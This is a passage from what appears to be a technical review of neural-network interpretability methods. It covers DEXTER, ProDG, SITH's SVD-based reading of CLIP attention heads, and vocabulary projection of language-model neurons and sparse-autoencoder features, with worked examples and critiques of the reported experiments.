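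| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| DRO with the true groups | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DRO with groups from B2T | 90.7% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| DRO with groups from DEXTER | 90.5% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% |

B2T (Bias-to-Text) finds its words in captions of images that the classifier got wrong. DEXTER's words were about as useful, and it found them without any images or labels. Sorting the photographs and retraining the classifier did require the images and their class labels, although the paper's results table marks the whole DEXTER procedure as using neither data nor labels.

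These accuracies are otherwise weak evidence about the quality of the words, because DRO accounts for most of the improvement and training with the true groups gave no higher accuracy than training with groups guessed from words. The words are better evidence that DEXTER can find a spurious feature, at least one as common and as easy to draw as water.

### ProDG

Unlike DEXTER and DORA, which use a network's neurons unchanged, *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) first replaces a layer's channels with combinations of them, because one visual feature is often spread over several channels. It then generates images for each new channel. When the network classifies a photograph, *ProDG* shows the user generated images for the channels that contributed most to the prediction.

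Let Φ(x) be the activations of a classifier's last convolutional layer for image x. ProDG multiplies them by a square matrix **U**, so the new activations are Z = **U** Φ(x). The matrix is orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects the activation space and that its transpose **U**ᵀ undoes it. If **W** holds the weights of the final linear layer, replacing them with **W U**ᵀ gives

(**W U**ᵀ)(**U** Φ(x)) = **W** Φ(x),

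so every prediction stays the same.

To choose **U**, the method measures how far one channel dominates. For channel c, it finds the position (h, w) in the image where the channel is most active and computes

purity = Z(c, h, w) / ‖Z(:, h, w)‖,

where the denominator is the length of the vector of all channels' activations at that position. A purity of 1 means that no other channel is active there.

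Suppose a layer has two channels with activations (3, 4). Their purities are 3/5 = 0.6 and 4/5 = 0.8. If **U** has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the new activations are (5, 0), and the first channel has a purity of 1. For a class with weights (2, 1), the original score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The new weights are (2, −1), and the score is still 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10.

ProDG generates images with FLUX, a newer model than Stable Diffusion. For each channel, it starts with the class name whose generated images give the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting **U** and adjusting the vectors that represent the prompt, following gradients through the classifier and FLUX. Two further loss terms keep each prompt close to its class name and make images of the same channel differ. Unlike DEXTER's phrases, the final prompts are vectors, so people have to interpret the images.

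Borycki and colleagues state that this procedure guarantees "absolute faithfulness" to the original predictions. The guarantee holds for any orthogonal matrix, including a random one, as derived above. The identical accuracies they report before and after the procedure, such as 73.3% for a ResNet-34, therefore do not indicate whether the new channels represent meaningful concepts.

The explanation can also leave out part of a prediction. ProDG ranks channels by their class weight times their average activation, but it first sets negative averages to zero. In the example, an image with the original activations (4, 1) has new activations of (3.2, −2.6). The first channel contributes 2 × 3.2 = 6.4 and the second −1 × −2.6 = 2.6, which add up to the image's score of 9. ProDG would set the −2.6 to zero and give the second channel no importance.

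In a user study, participants saw explanations based on ImageNet classes and chose the one that fitted an image. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two methods that take their example patches from real photographs. Accuracy was lower for bird species, which look much more alike than ImageNet classes. Borycki and colleagues don't give the number of participants, but the reported p-value is consistent with only about 60 to 80 answers on ImageNet.

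Participants also ranked the three methods by how well their explanations reflected the network's decision. ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). The text reports significant differences between ProDG and InfoDisent and between InfoDisent and EPIC, but not between ProDG and EPIC. This can't be right, because the gap between ProDG and EPIC is the largest and the test uses the same threshold for every pair. Most likely, only that gap was significant.

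ProDG adjusts **U** to make the channels pure for generated images. None of the experiments measures whether they are also pure for real photographs, which are the images the classifier was built for.

### What the image generator contributes

Without a generator, activation maximization can choose any image x. With a generator G, it can choose only a prompt e, and the search becomes

e* = argmax f(G(e)).

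Generated images can't show a concept that the generator can't draw, however strongly the neuron responds to it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 for Chinese watermarks, 6 for cardboard boxes and 3 for shelves. If the generator can't draw Chinese characters, the search will return boxes. The images will look convincing and activate the neuron, so nothing will indicate that the main concept is missing. DORA had no generator to limit its search, so it found such watermark detectors, but its images look far less natural.

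Borycki and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they call generative prior bias, and suggest using a specialized generator for specialized subjects. They present ProDG as suitable for fields such as healthcare, where privacy rules restrict access to data. However, they tested it only on everyday objects, birds, dogs and cars, which a general image generator can draw well. Someone would still need access to medical images to train a medical generator.

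For DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues use Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker to discard inappropriate images. This is reasonable, but it means DEXTER can't show that a classifier responds to nudity. Yet Bykov and colleagues found a cluster of neurons for explicit content in CLIP.

A generator can also add details that the classifier ignores. If Stable Diffusion always draws snow around a dog sled, snow will appear in the descriptions and probably in the report, whether or not the classifier uses it. One could check for this by generating images from the class name alone and describing those too. Only features that are more common in DEXTER's images would then count as evidence about the classifier. The comparison of two FairFaces networks works in a similar way.

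Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether DEXTER recovers from a misleading start. They replaced the first word that the method remembers for a gap with a wrong one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The classifier then assigned 76.8% of the final images to the right class, compared with 75.4% without the wrong word. They conclude that the classifier's feedback corrects biases from BERT or Stable Diffusion.

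The test shows only that the search can escape from a bad starting point, because it changed the starting word but kept BERT, CLIP and Stable Diffusion the same. It doesn't show what happens when Stable Diffusion can't draw the right concept or always draws it with something else. The team also generated three sets of images from the same phrases and got similar scores each time, but this measures only random variation within one generator.

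Experimenters could test this more directly by adding an artefact that the generator can't draw, such as a particular hospital's mark on an X-ray, to a classifier's training images. The classifier would learn to rely on the artefact, so the experimenters would know what a correct explanation should mention. They could then see whether DEXTER or ProDG fails visibly, with images that hardly activate the class, or returns a plausible but incomplete explanation.

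## Reading concepts from the weights of CLIP's attention heads

Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads (SITH) runs no images through the network, so it doesn't depend on what an image generator can produce. Gentile and colleagues apply it to the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder. They split each head's value-output matrix into pairs of directions, one in the head's input and one in its output, and use CLIP's text encoder to describe these directions in words.

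They mainly study OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images from the web (LAION-2B). Its image encoder has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and they analyse the last four layers.

### What a head reads and writes

An attention head averages the token vectors, weighted by its attention pattern, and multiplies the average x by its value-output matrix **W**. It then adds the result, x**W**, to the residual stream. In this model, **W** is 1,024 by 1,024, but the head compresses x to 64 numbers before expanding them again, so it can write in at most 64 independent directions.

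Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds such a set of directions. It rewrites any matrix as

**W** = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the u's are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and so do the v's. The singular values σ are never negative, and the largest comes first. Multiplying by x gives

x**W** = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + ….

The head thus reads the input's component along u₁, multiplies it by σ₁, and writes the result along v₁. It does the same for every other pair.

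Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the rows of **W** are (0.4, 1.2) and (−0.3, 1.6). SVD splits this matrix into two pairs:

- σ₁ = 2, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (0, 1)
- σ₂ = 0.5, u₂ = (0.8, −0.6), v₂ = (1, 0)

For x = (3, 1), the matches with u₁ and u₂ are 2.6 and 1.8. The head writes 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 along v₁ and 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 along v₂, which gives (0.9, 5.2), the same as multiplying x by **W**.

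The decomposition is exact, but its directions need not match concepts. Suppose a head reads two perpendicular directions and writes "red" for one and "orange" for the other, equally strongly. If "red" is (1, 0) and "orange" is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8, so they can't both be singular vectors, which must be perpendicular. SVD instead returns the directions of their sum, with a singular value of 1.34, and their difference, with 0.45. The first would look like a reddish orange, and the second is "red minus orange", which has no obvious name. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can also rotate their singular vectors into new mixtures.

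Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves **W** unchanged, so the signs the software returns are arbitrary. Both directions of each vector matter, because if x contains the opposite of u, the head writes the opposite of v. Gentile and colleagues allow for the arbitrary signs when they compare vectors before and after fine-tuning, but they describe only one direction of each vector.

### COMP

To translate a writing direction v into words, SITH projects it into CLIP's shared space and subtracts the average image vector. The candidate descriptions are about 1.35 million words and phrases from ConceptNet, a multilingual graph of general knowledge. SITH encodes them with CLIP's text encoder and subtracts the average encoding from each.

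Listing the phrases nearest to v would be the simplest description. Instead, SITH looks for a few phrases whose weighted sum approximates v, with no negative weights. The algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), works as follows:

1. Score every phrase and select the best one.
2. Refit the weights of all the selected phrases to bring their sum as close to v as possible.
3. Subtract this sum from v. What is left over is the residual r.
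4. Repeat with the new residual until there are K phrases.

The score of phrase i, with text vector γᵢ, is

score(i) = r · γᵢ + (λ / |S|) Σ γᵢ · γⱼ,

where S is the set of phrases selected so far and the sum runs over the phrases j in S. The first term rewards phrases that account for what is still missing, and the second rewards phrases similar to those already chosen. S is empty at the first step, so the pseudocode in the supplement sets the second term to zero there. The first phrase is therefore simply the one nearest to v. Gentile and colleagues usually take λ = 0.3 and K = 5.

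Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) represents a red apple and the vocabulary contains four phrases.

| Phrase | Text vector | Similarity to v | Second-step score, λ = 0 | Second-step score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 1) | 0.80 | already selected | already selected |
| green apple | (−0.05, 1.00) | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| red | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| brick | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

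The two nearest phrases are "apple" and "green apple", so listing them would suggest the wrong colour. COMP also starts with "apple", at a weight of 0.8, which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0). "Green apple" can't account for any of this residual, so its score drops and COMP selects "red" next. After refitting, v is approximately 0.61 × red + 0.68 × apple.

With λ = 0, the method would choose "brick" instead, and 0.8 × apple + 0.6 × brick also reproduces v exactly. COMP prefers "red" because CLIP's text encoder places it closer to "apple" than "brick" is, not because of anything in the head. This preference is usually sensible, but it would make a direction that really did combine apples and bricks look more coherent than it is. Such combinations do exist; for example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

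### Comparison with TextSpan

SITH builds on TextSpan, which describes the same heads from their activations. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt run ImageNet photographs through CLIP and record what each head contributes to the final image vector. For each head, they search 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT for the one along which the head's contributions vary most. They remove the component along that description from the contributions and repeat the search. As *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) explains, the removal ensures that each new description accounts for variation the earlier ones missed.

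The result is a list for the whole head. For one head in layer 20, the list includes "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends", so the head seems to respond to the number of people or things in an image. Another head's list is much harder to summarize because it includes Samoa, the letter K and "Urban nostalgia".

SITH gives up to 64 descriptions per head. In layer 23, for example, it associates head 8's first four output directions with red, purple, blue and orange. Other heads specialize in materials, letters, places or people. Gentile and colleagues report that many of these themes match TextSpan's. This agreement is encouraging because only TextSpan used photographs to choose its descriptions, although both methods rely on the same text encoder.

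TextSpan takes into account how much a head's output varies in practice, which SITH cannot do. Suppose one pair of directions has σ = 3, but x · u has a standard deviation of only 0.1 across images. The amount written along v then has a standard deviation of 0.3. If another pair has σ = 1 and x · u has a standard deviation of 1, the amount written along its v has a standard deviation of 1. SITH would list the first pair as dominant, whereas TextSpan would pick out the second. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of a writing direction also depends on the attention pattern and on how well the input matches u.

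But TextSpan measures only the variation that ImageNet produces. If a direction responds to something ImageNet doesn't contain, as the Star Wars neuron that Bykov and colleagues found in CLIP does, its output will barely vary and TextSpan will probably miss it. SITH can still find the direction, and a user could then collect suitable images to see how much the network uses it.

The reading directions show why such a check matters. The table gives Gentile and colleagues' summaries for the head that specializes in colours.

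| Pair | Head reads | Head writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red |
| 2 | orange | purple |
| 3 | yellow | blue |
| 4 | light green | orange |
| 5 | brown | yellow and blue |

They regard this as strong semantic alignment because both sides are colours. Read literally, however, the third row means that the head writes "blue" when its input contains yellow, although one would expect it to write the colour in its input. The arbitrary sign can't explain this mismatch, because flipping it reverses both sides.

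The descriptions of the reading directions may be less reliable. CLIP learned its final projection for the vector that represents the whole image at the end of the network, but a head reads mostly from patches earlier in the network. Gentile and colleagues did find that words reproduce reading directions slightly less well than writing directions. Running a few plain yellow and blue images through CLIP and recording what the head writes would show whether the table is right.

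### Testing the descriptions

Gentile and colleagues first measured two properties of the descriptions. Fidelity is the cosine between v and the vector rebuilt from its phrases. Coherence is how clearly the phrases share one theme, as rated from 1 to 5 by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model. Lists of the nearest phrases were coherent but had low fidelity, even with 50 phrases. Matching pursuit without the coherence term had high fidelity but often chose unrelated phrases. COMP came close to the nearest-phrase lists on coherence and to matching pursuit on fidelity.

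The plot of average fidelity over the last four layers has a scale that only goes up to about 0.6, even for descriptions with 50 phrases. At a cosine of 0.6, the rebuilt vector accounts for 36% of the squared length of v. Most of the direction therefore remains unexplained, and the usual five-phrase descriptions explain even less of it.

Some of the loss comes from translating the 1,024-dimensional residual stream into the 768-dimensional shared space. Gentile and colleagues also suspect that some directions contain information that has no name. Fidelity and coherence were lower in earlier layers, probably because ConceptNet has fewer words for simple visual patterns and because the final projection fits those layers less well.

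Neither test includes random directions. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions had a theme as often as those for neurons, so a coherent description is weak evidence on its own. COMP also selects for coherence, so a high rating is less surprising. A suitable baseline would replace a head's 64 writing directions with random combinations of them and describe those. If the combinations got equally coherent and faithful descriptions, the theme would belong to the head as a whole, and SITH's claim to identify separate concepts within a head would be doubtful.

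The team then replaced every writing direction in the last layer with its rebuilt version and had CLIP classify photographs from four collections, including ImageNet. Accuracy hardly changed, so the phrases preserve what these tasks need from the layer, despite the low cosines. The test is more demanding the more the layer's heads contribute to accuracy, so the team also reports accuracy with all of them set to zero. Preserving accuracy doesn't confirm that the phrases describe the directions correctly, because "apple" and "brick" would preserve the red apple direction just as well as "apple" and "red" do.

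The third test compares the descriptions with real images. For each writing direction, the team retrieved the CC12M images whose vectors at that layer were most similar to the direction. A vision-language model then rated how well these images fitted the description, on a scale from 0 to 2. SITH scored high in all four layers and highest in the last. TextSpan scored lower, even with ConceptNet, but it describes whole heads, so its descriptions can't be expected to match the images for a single direction.

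This is better evidence than the coherence ratings, because the images played no part in choosing the phrases. But the scoring is lenient, since the model is told to be imaginative and to accept symbolic or metaphorical connections, and one clear match among four images can earn the top score if the others don't contradict it. The retrieved images also show only one end of each direction. Since their vectors combine the contributions of all the layers up to that point, a good match shows that the direction is associated with the concept but doesn't show that this head writes it.

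### Editing CLIP by changing singular values

A stronger test is to change the directions that supposedly represent a concept and see whether CLIP's behaviour changes accordingly. Setting a pair's σ to zero removes that pair of directions from a head without affecting the head's other pairs.

Gentile and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious feature. GPT-5-mini read the descriptions of all 4,096 writing directions in the last four layers and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each referred to an outdoor scene or location. The team removed every direction rated 3 or higher. CLIP then classified the birds by comparing images with text, without training on the task.

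| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen with TextSpan removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen with SITH removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random directions made CLIP slightly worse, so the descriptions must have identified directions that carry information about the background. This is the best evidence that SITH's descriptions reflect what the heads do.

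The evidence that single directions are better targets than whole heads is weaker. SITH beat TextSpan by only 2.6 points in the worst group, using a TextSpan result that Gentile and colleagues recomputed by setting heads to zero. Gandelsman and colleagues originally reported an improvement from 48% to 73% when they replaced each head's output with its average over images. The 73% is higher than SITH's result, but computing the average requires images.

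SITH also didn't discover the bias. The researchers already knew that backgrounds were the problem and told GPT-5-mini to look for them, whereas DEXTER found words such as "fence" and "lake" without being told what to look for. With an unfamiliar classifier, someone would have to read thousands of descriptions and guess which matter.

The other two edits had small effects. To make CLIP less likely to retrieve unsafe images and captions, the team had GPT-5-mini rate the descriptions for violence, sexual content and five other categories. They set σ to zero for directions rated 4 or 5, and to −1 for those rated 3, to push the image vector away from unsafe content. They tested the edit on ViSU, a collection of paired safe and unsafe images and captions. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the matching safe item was among the first ten results. Safe-CLIP is a model that other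 researchers trained to make CLIP less likely to retrieve unsafe content.

| Query | Unedited CLIP | Edited with SITH | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

For unsafe queries, the edit raised scores by 0.2 and 1.5 points, while Safe-CLIP scored far higher. Gentile and colleagues emphasize that their model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so does the unedited CLIP. Safe-CLIP started from a different version of CLIP, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

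The edit may have achieved little because it left most of CLIP unchanged. The text encoder processes unsafe text as before, and the image encoder can still represent unsafe content through its earlier layers and its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Setting σ to −1 is also crude, because it reverses what the head writes but discards the original strength. A direction with σ = 0.2 becomes five times as strong in reverse.

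For the last edit, the team strengthened the directions related to a classification task and weakened the others. They needed only the class names, which they broke down into concepts with COMP. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures and from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft, while random changes lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The gains are consistent, but on the usual test set of 3,333 aircraft photographs, 0.3 points is only ten photographs. Gentile and colleagues also don't explain how they set the threshold used in the scaling. Choosing it by accuracy would require labelled images.

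### What changes when CLIP is fine-tuned

SITH can also compare two versions of a model without test images. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the last four layers on flowers, pets or birds. They did this both by adjusting all the weights in these matrices and by using LoRA, which restricts the change to a small number of directions.

They then matched each head's writing directions before fine-tuning with those after it and averaged the similarities, giving more weight to directions with large singular values. The similarities were high for all three collections and both training methods. They concluded from this that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features instead of creating new ones.

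High similarity shows that the directions barely moved, but not that their weights changed. If fine-tuning only changed the singular values, the new matrix would be **U Σ′ V**ᵀ and the difference from the old one would be

Δ**W** = **U** (**Σ′** − **Σ**) **V**ᵀ.

The singular vectors of the difference would then be the same as those of the original matrix, except possibly for their order and signs, as long as no two changes are the same size. The team doesn't report comparing the two sets of vectors, which would test this directly.

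Instead, they used COMP to describe the singular vectors of Δ**W**. The descriptions included "alpine flowers" and "oriental photinia" after training on flowers, "english bulldog" after training on pets, and "black catbird" after training on birds. GPT-5-mini judged most of the descriptions relevant to the task in every setting.

These examples are specific enough to suggest that the change in the weights reflects the new data. The percentages are less informative, because a description counted as relevant if any of its phrases fitted a broad subject. The subject for flowers included trees and natural environments, and the one for birds included animals in general.

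By that standard, the original CLIP also has "bird" directions. In its head for colours, the phrases describing the direction that writes yellow and blue include "nashville warbler", apparently because of the bird's plumage. To check how meaningful the percentages are, one could apply the question about birds to the model trained on flowers. Only a clear difference between the models would show that the descriptions reflect the training data.

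### Bias in a method without images

Gentile and colleagues present SITH as free from the bias that a probe dataset introduces. This is largely true for the choice of images, because SITH's singular vectors depend only on the weights, whereas a TextSpan description can change when someone replaces ImageNet with another collection. However, SITH's descriptions still depend on data in several ways.

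The first is CLIP's own training data. An explanation should reveal any bias that comes from this data, and the Waterbirds experiment shows that SITH can help locate it.

CLIP's text encoder is a second influence, though harder to notice, because it supplies the meaning of every phrase and learned from the same captions as the image encoder. In a larger version of CLIP, for example, the phrases for a dark blue direction include "facebooks", probably because of the colour of the company's logo, and those for a dark purple direction include "asexual", probably because of the colours of a pride flag. Someone who read only these two words might conclude that the head recognizes social media or sexuality. The other phrases, such as "navy look" and "amethysts", make the colour clear, but five phrases may not always be enough to correct such a misunderstanding. The word "apple" is also ambiguous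 if many of the captions containing it describe laptops.

The concept vocabulary also matters. Gentile and colleagues compared ConceptNet with three other lists:

| Vocabulary | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TextSpan | 3,498 | image descriptions by ChatGPT |
| SpLiCE | 15,000 | frequent words and word pairs in web captions |
| WordNet | 153,000 | a database of English words |
| ConceptNet | 1.35 million | a multilingual graph of general knowledge |

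ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity with every method and number of phrases. Its size allows finer distinctions, whereas SpLiCE excludes near-duplicates and so may not distinguish "cherry red" from "scarlet red". ConceptNet also contains the unsafe terms needed for the retrieval experiment, which TextSpan and SpLiCE lack.

But a larger list will fit almost any vector better, including a meaningless one. If the phrases were independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for another random direction would have a cosine of about 0.13 from a list of 3,498 phrases and about 0.18 from a list of 1.35 million. So higher fidelity is only partly a sign of better descriptions. Random directions would be a useful baseline here too, since only the improvement beyond theirs would be evidence that ConceptNet gives better descriptions.

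Subtracting the average image vector from CC12M may also distort the descriptions. The subtraction makes sense for the vector of a whole image, which contains this average, but a writing direction is only a change to such a vector and need not contain it. Suppose a direction is (0, 1) in the shared space and the average image vector is (0.6, 0). Subtracting the average and rescaling gives (−0.51, 0.86), so the direction gains a component unrelated to the head. Every other direction gains a similar component. Repeating the analysis with an average from different images, or with none, would show how much this affects the descriptions.

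Language models rate the coherence of the descriptions, their fit with images and their relevance to fine-tuning, and also select which directions to remove. GPT-5-mini selects these directions using only the phrases that describe them, so an error in a description can lead directly to a wrong edit. The selection may also depend on the model's own standard for what is unsafe. The team publishes the exact instructions, which makes these judgements easier to examine, but doesn't compare the judgements with human ones.

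The same themes recurred in the four CLIP models the team examined, which differ in size, architecture and training. On their project page, Gentile and colleagues suggest that heads with specialized roles may be universal in models trained like CLIP. The recurrence gives some support for this, but all four models learned to match web images with captions, so they could share biases as well as concepts.

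### Applying SITH to other networks

SVD works on the value-output matrices of any transformer, but an ordinary image classifier has no matching text encoder for naming the resulting directions. A user could multiply each writing direction by the weights of the last layer to see which classes it supports, but the vocabulary would then be limited to class names. For example, a direction for stripes might be labeled "zebra" and "tiger".

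Another option is to fit a linear map into CLIP's space, as Text2Concept does. This would allow any phrase, but fitting the map would require images again. Language models have a simpler solution, because they already convert residual vectors into scores for words.

Even within CLIP, SITH leaves out the feed-forward layers, which contain about twice as many weights as the attention layers in a standard transformer. SVD can't describe them in the same way because they apply a non-linear function between their two matrices. SITH also leaves out the matrices that determine the attention pattern, so it shows what a head can move between tokens but not when it does so. Gentile and colleagues plan to extend the method to both.

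## Reading language-model features from weights

Researchers can use a language model's own embedding and unembedding to translate a direction inside the model into words, so they don't need a second model such as CLIP's text encoder. The method works for single neurons and attention heads, and several recent studies apply it to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Naming an SAE feature from its weights requires no example texts, although training the SAE requires a lot of text.

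### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection multiplies a direction by one of these two token tables. Multiplying by the unembedding shows which tokens a component promotes when it writes along the direction, and multiplying by the embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate a component that reads along it.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens. A neuron reads along (0.5, 2) and writes along (2, 0).

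| Token | Embedding | Reading score | Unembedding | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (0, 1) | 2 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| tea | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 2 |
| law | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0) | −1 |

The neuron responds most to "cup" and promotes "tea". With an activation of 1, it adds the writing scores to the three tokens' scores. Each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the tokens were equally likely before, the probability of "tea" rises from 33% to 80% and that of "law" falls to 4%.

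Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied this idea to the writing directions of feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its hidden neurons,

FFN(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the direction that neuron i reads, vᵢ is the direction it writes, and f is a non-linear function. Adding mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream multiplies the probability of each token, before normalization, by exp(mᵢ e · vᵢ), where e is the token's unembedding vector. The product e · vᵢ depends only on the weights, so a neuron promotes its tokens in the same order whenever it is active. The input determines only how strongly.

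Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns among the top 30 tokens of each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 and 160 in a model trained on Wikipedia. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. In BERT, random directions had done as well as neurons. The baseline used only ten random vectors, but an intervention also supports the result. When the team increased the weight of ten neurons in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half.

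*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all of a transformer's weights. For an attention head, Dar and colleagues multiply the value-output matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides. This gives every pair of tokens a score that estimates how much reading the first promotes the second. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, or about 2.5 billion pairs per head, so people can look only at the highest scores. Dar and colleagues also project the columns of a head's matrices one at a time, whereas SITH uses singular vectors.

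Their derivation ignores layer normalization and bias terms, and it requires a linear output layer, which GPT-2 has and BERT lacks. To test the approach, they took a model fine-tuned to judge film reviews and used the shared vocabulary to translate its weights into those of a second model without this training. In 30% of the attempts, the resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the other attempts did worse. The vocabulary therefore captures something that the two models have in common.

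### What a sparse autoencoder learns

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their token lists are mixed. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, and no choice of neurons can separate them all.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. It takes a layer's activation vector x, computes a longer vector z of feature activations, and rebuilds x from them:

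z = σ(x **W**ₑ + bₑ), x̂ = z **W**d + bd.

Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each feature has an encoder direction, a column of **W**ₑ, that helps determine when the feature is active. It also has a decoder direction, a row of **W**d, that the SAE adds to x̂ in proportion to the feature's activation. Suppose a feature has the encoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. For x = (3, 1), the feature's activation is 2.6 − 1 = 1.6, so the SAE adds 1.6 times the decoder direction to x̂.

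Researchers usually name features from the texts that activate them most, which can be misleading. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead multiply each feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and its encoder direction by the embedding matrix. They apply this to sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Three tests of token coherence

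Any direction has ten highest-scoring tokens, so Liu and Deng need a way to decide whether the list means anything. They use three measures:

- Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling. For two tokens, it is 1 minus the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
- Cosine similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten tokens.
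- Top-100 entropy measures how evenly the scores, converted to probabilities, are spread over the top 100 tokens. It is low when a few tokens dominate.

For the decoder projection, each cutoff is the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. A feature in any layer counts as semantic if it passes all three tests. In Gemma-2-9B, one such feature promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", and another promotes words for freezers, ice and cold.

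The spelling test favours forms of one word over groups of related words. "Trust" and "trusts" have a similarity of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, while "coffee" and "tea" have 1 − 5/6 = 0.17. Geva and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that promotes drinks and snacks, and a feature like that would be less likely to pass. "Token-coherent" therefore describes the features that pass more accurately than "semantic" does.

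The table gives the share of token-coherent features, averaged across layers. The last two columns give the decoder result when Liu and Deng move all three cutoffs.

| Model | Decoder | Encoder | Decoder, loose cutoffs (25th percentile) | Decoder, strict cutoffs (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | 50.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | 33.4% | 6.9% |

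The figure of a quarter results largely from the choice of cutoffs. With cutoffs at the median, half of the features in the calibration layer pass each test, whatever the model has learned.

The decoder's entropy cutoff also varies in strictness between models. It corresponds to an even spread over 1.7 tokens in Gemma-2-9B and over 18 in Llama. The encoder's cutoff corresponds to an even spread over more than 99 of the 100 tokens in all three models. A feature can pass that test without noticeably favouring any token, so the encoder's entropy adds little evidence that a feature has a clear meaning.

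### Different depth patterns in Gemma and Llama

The cutoffs have less effect on how the share changes from layer to layer. For the decoder projection, the ranking of layers stayed nearly the same at every setting from loose to strict, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking.

In both Gemma models, token-coherent features are common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama, the decoder projection finds almost none in the early layers and over 50% in the last one, while the encoder projection finds many in the early layers and almost none after the first third of the network.

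Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the token tables. Gemma uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, while Llama has two. In Gemma, a feature's encoder and decoder directions are also similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8. An early feature that recognizes "trust" will therefore also seem to promote "trust", even if later layers use it for something else. Llama's separate tables let researchers distinguish features that recognize tokens from features that predict them.

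This explanation is plausible, but the comparison includes only one model with separate tables. The SAEs also came from different collections, and those for Llama have twice as many features as those for Gemma-2-9B. A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they share the table.

### The language-model judge and the ablations

Liu and Deng checked the labels by using Llama-3-70B-Instruct to classify whether five top tokens from each feature expressed one coherent meaning. They did this for 1,000 token-coherent features and 1,000 others in each of eight layers, for both projections in all three models. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the two groups were the same size, this kappa means that the model's classifications matched the test results for about 92% of features.

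The sample made agreement easier because every feature in the second group had failed all three tests. It left out features that had passed one or two, where mistakes are most likely. The judge also used the same kind of token list that the tests had scored, so it could confirm that a list was coherent but not that the feature does what the list suggests.

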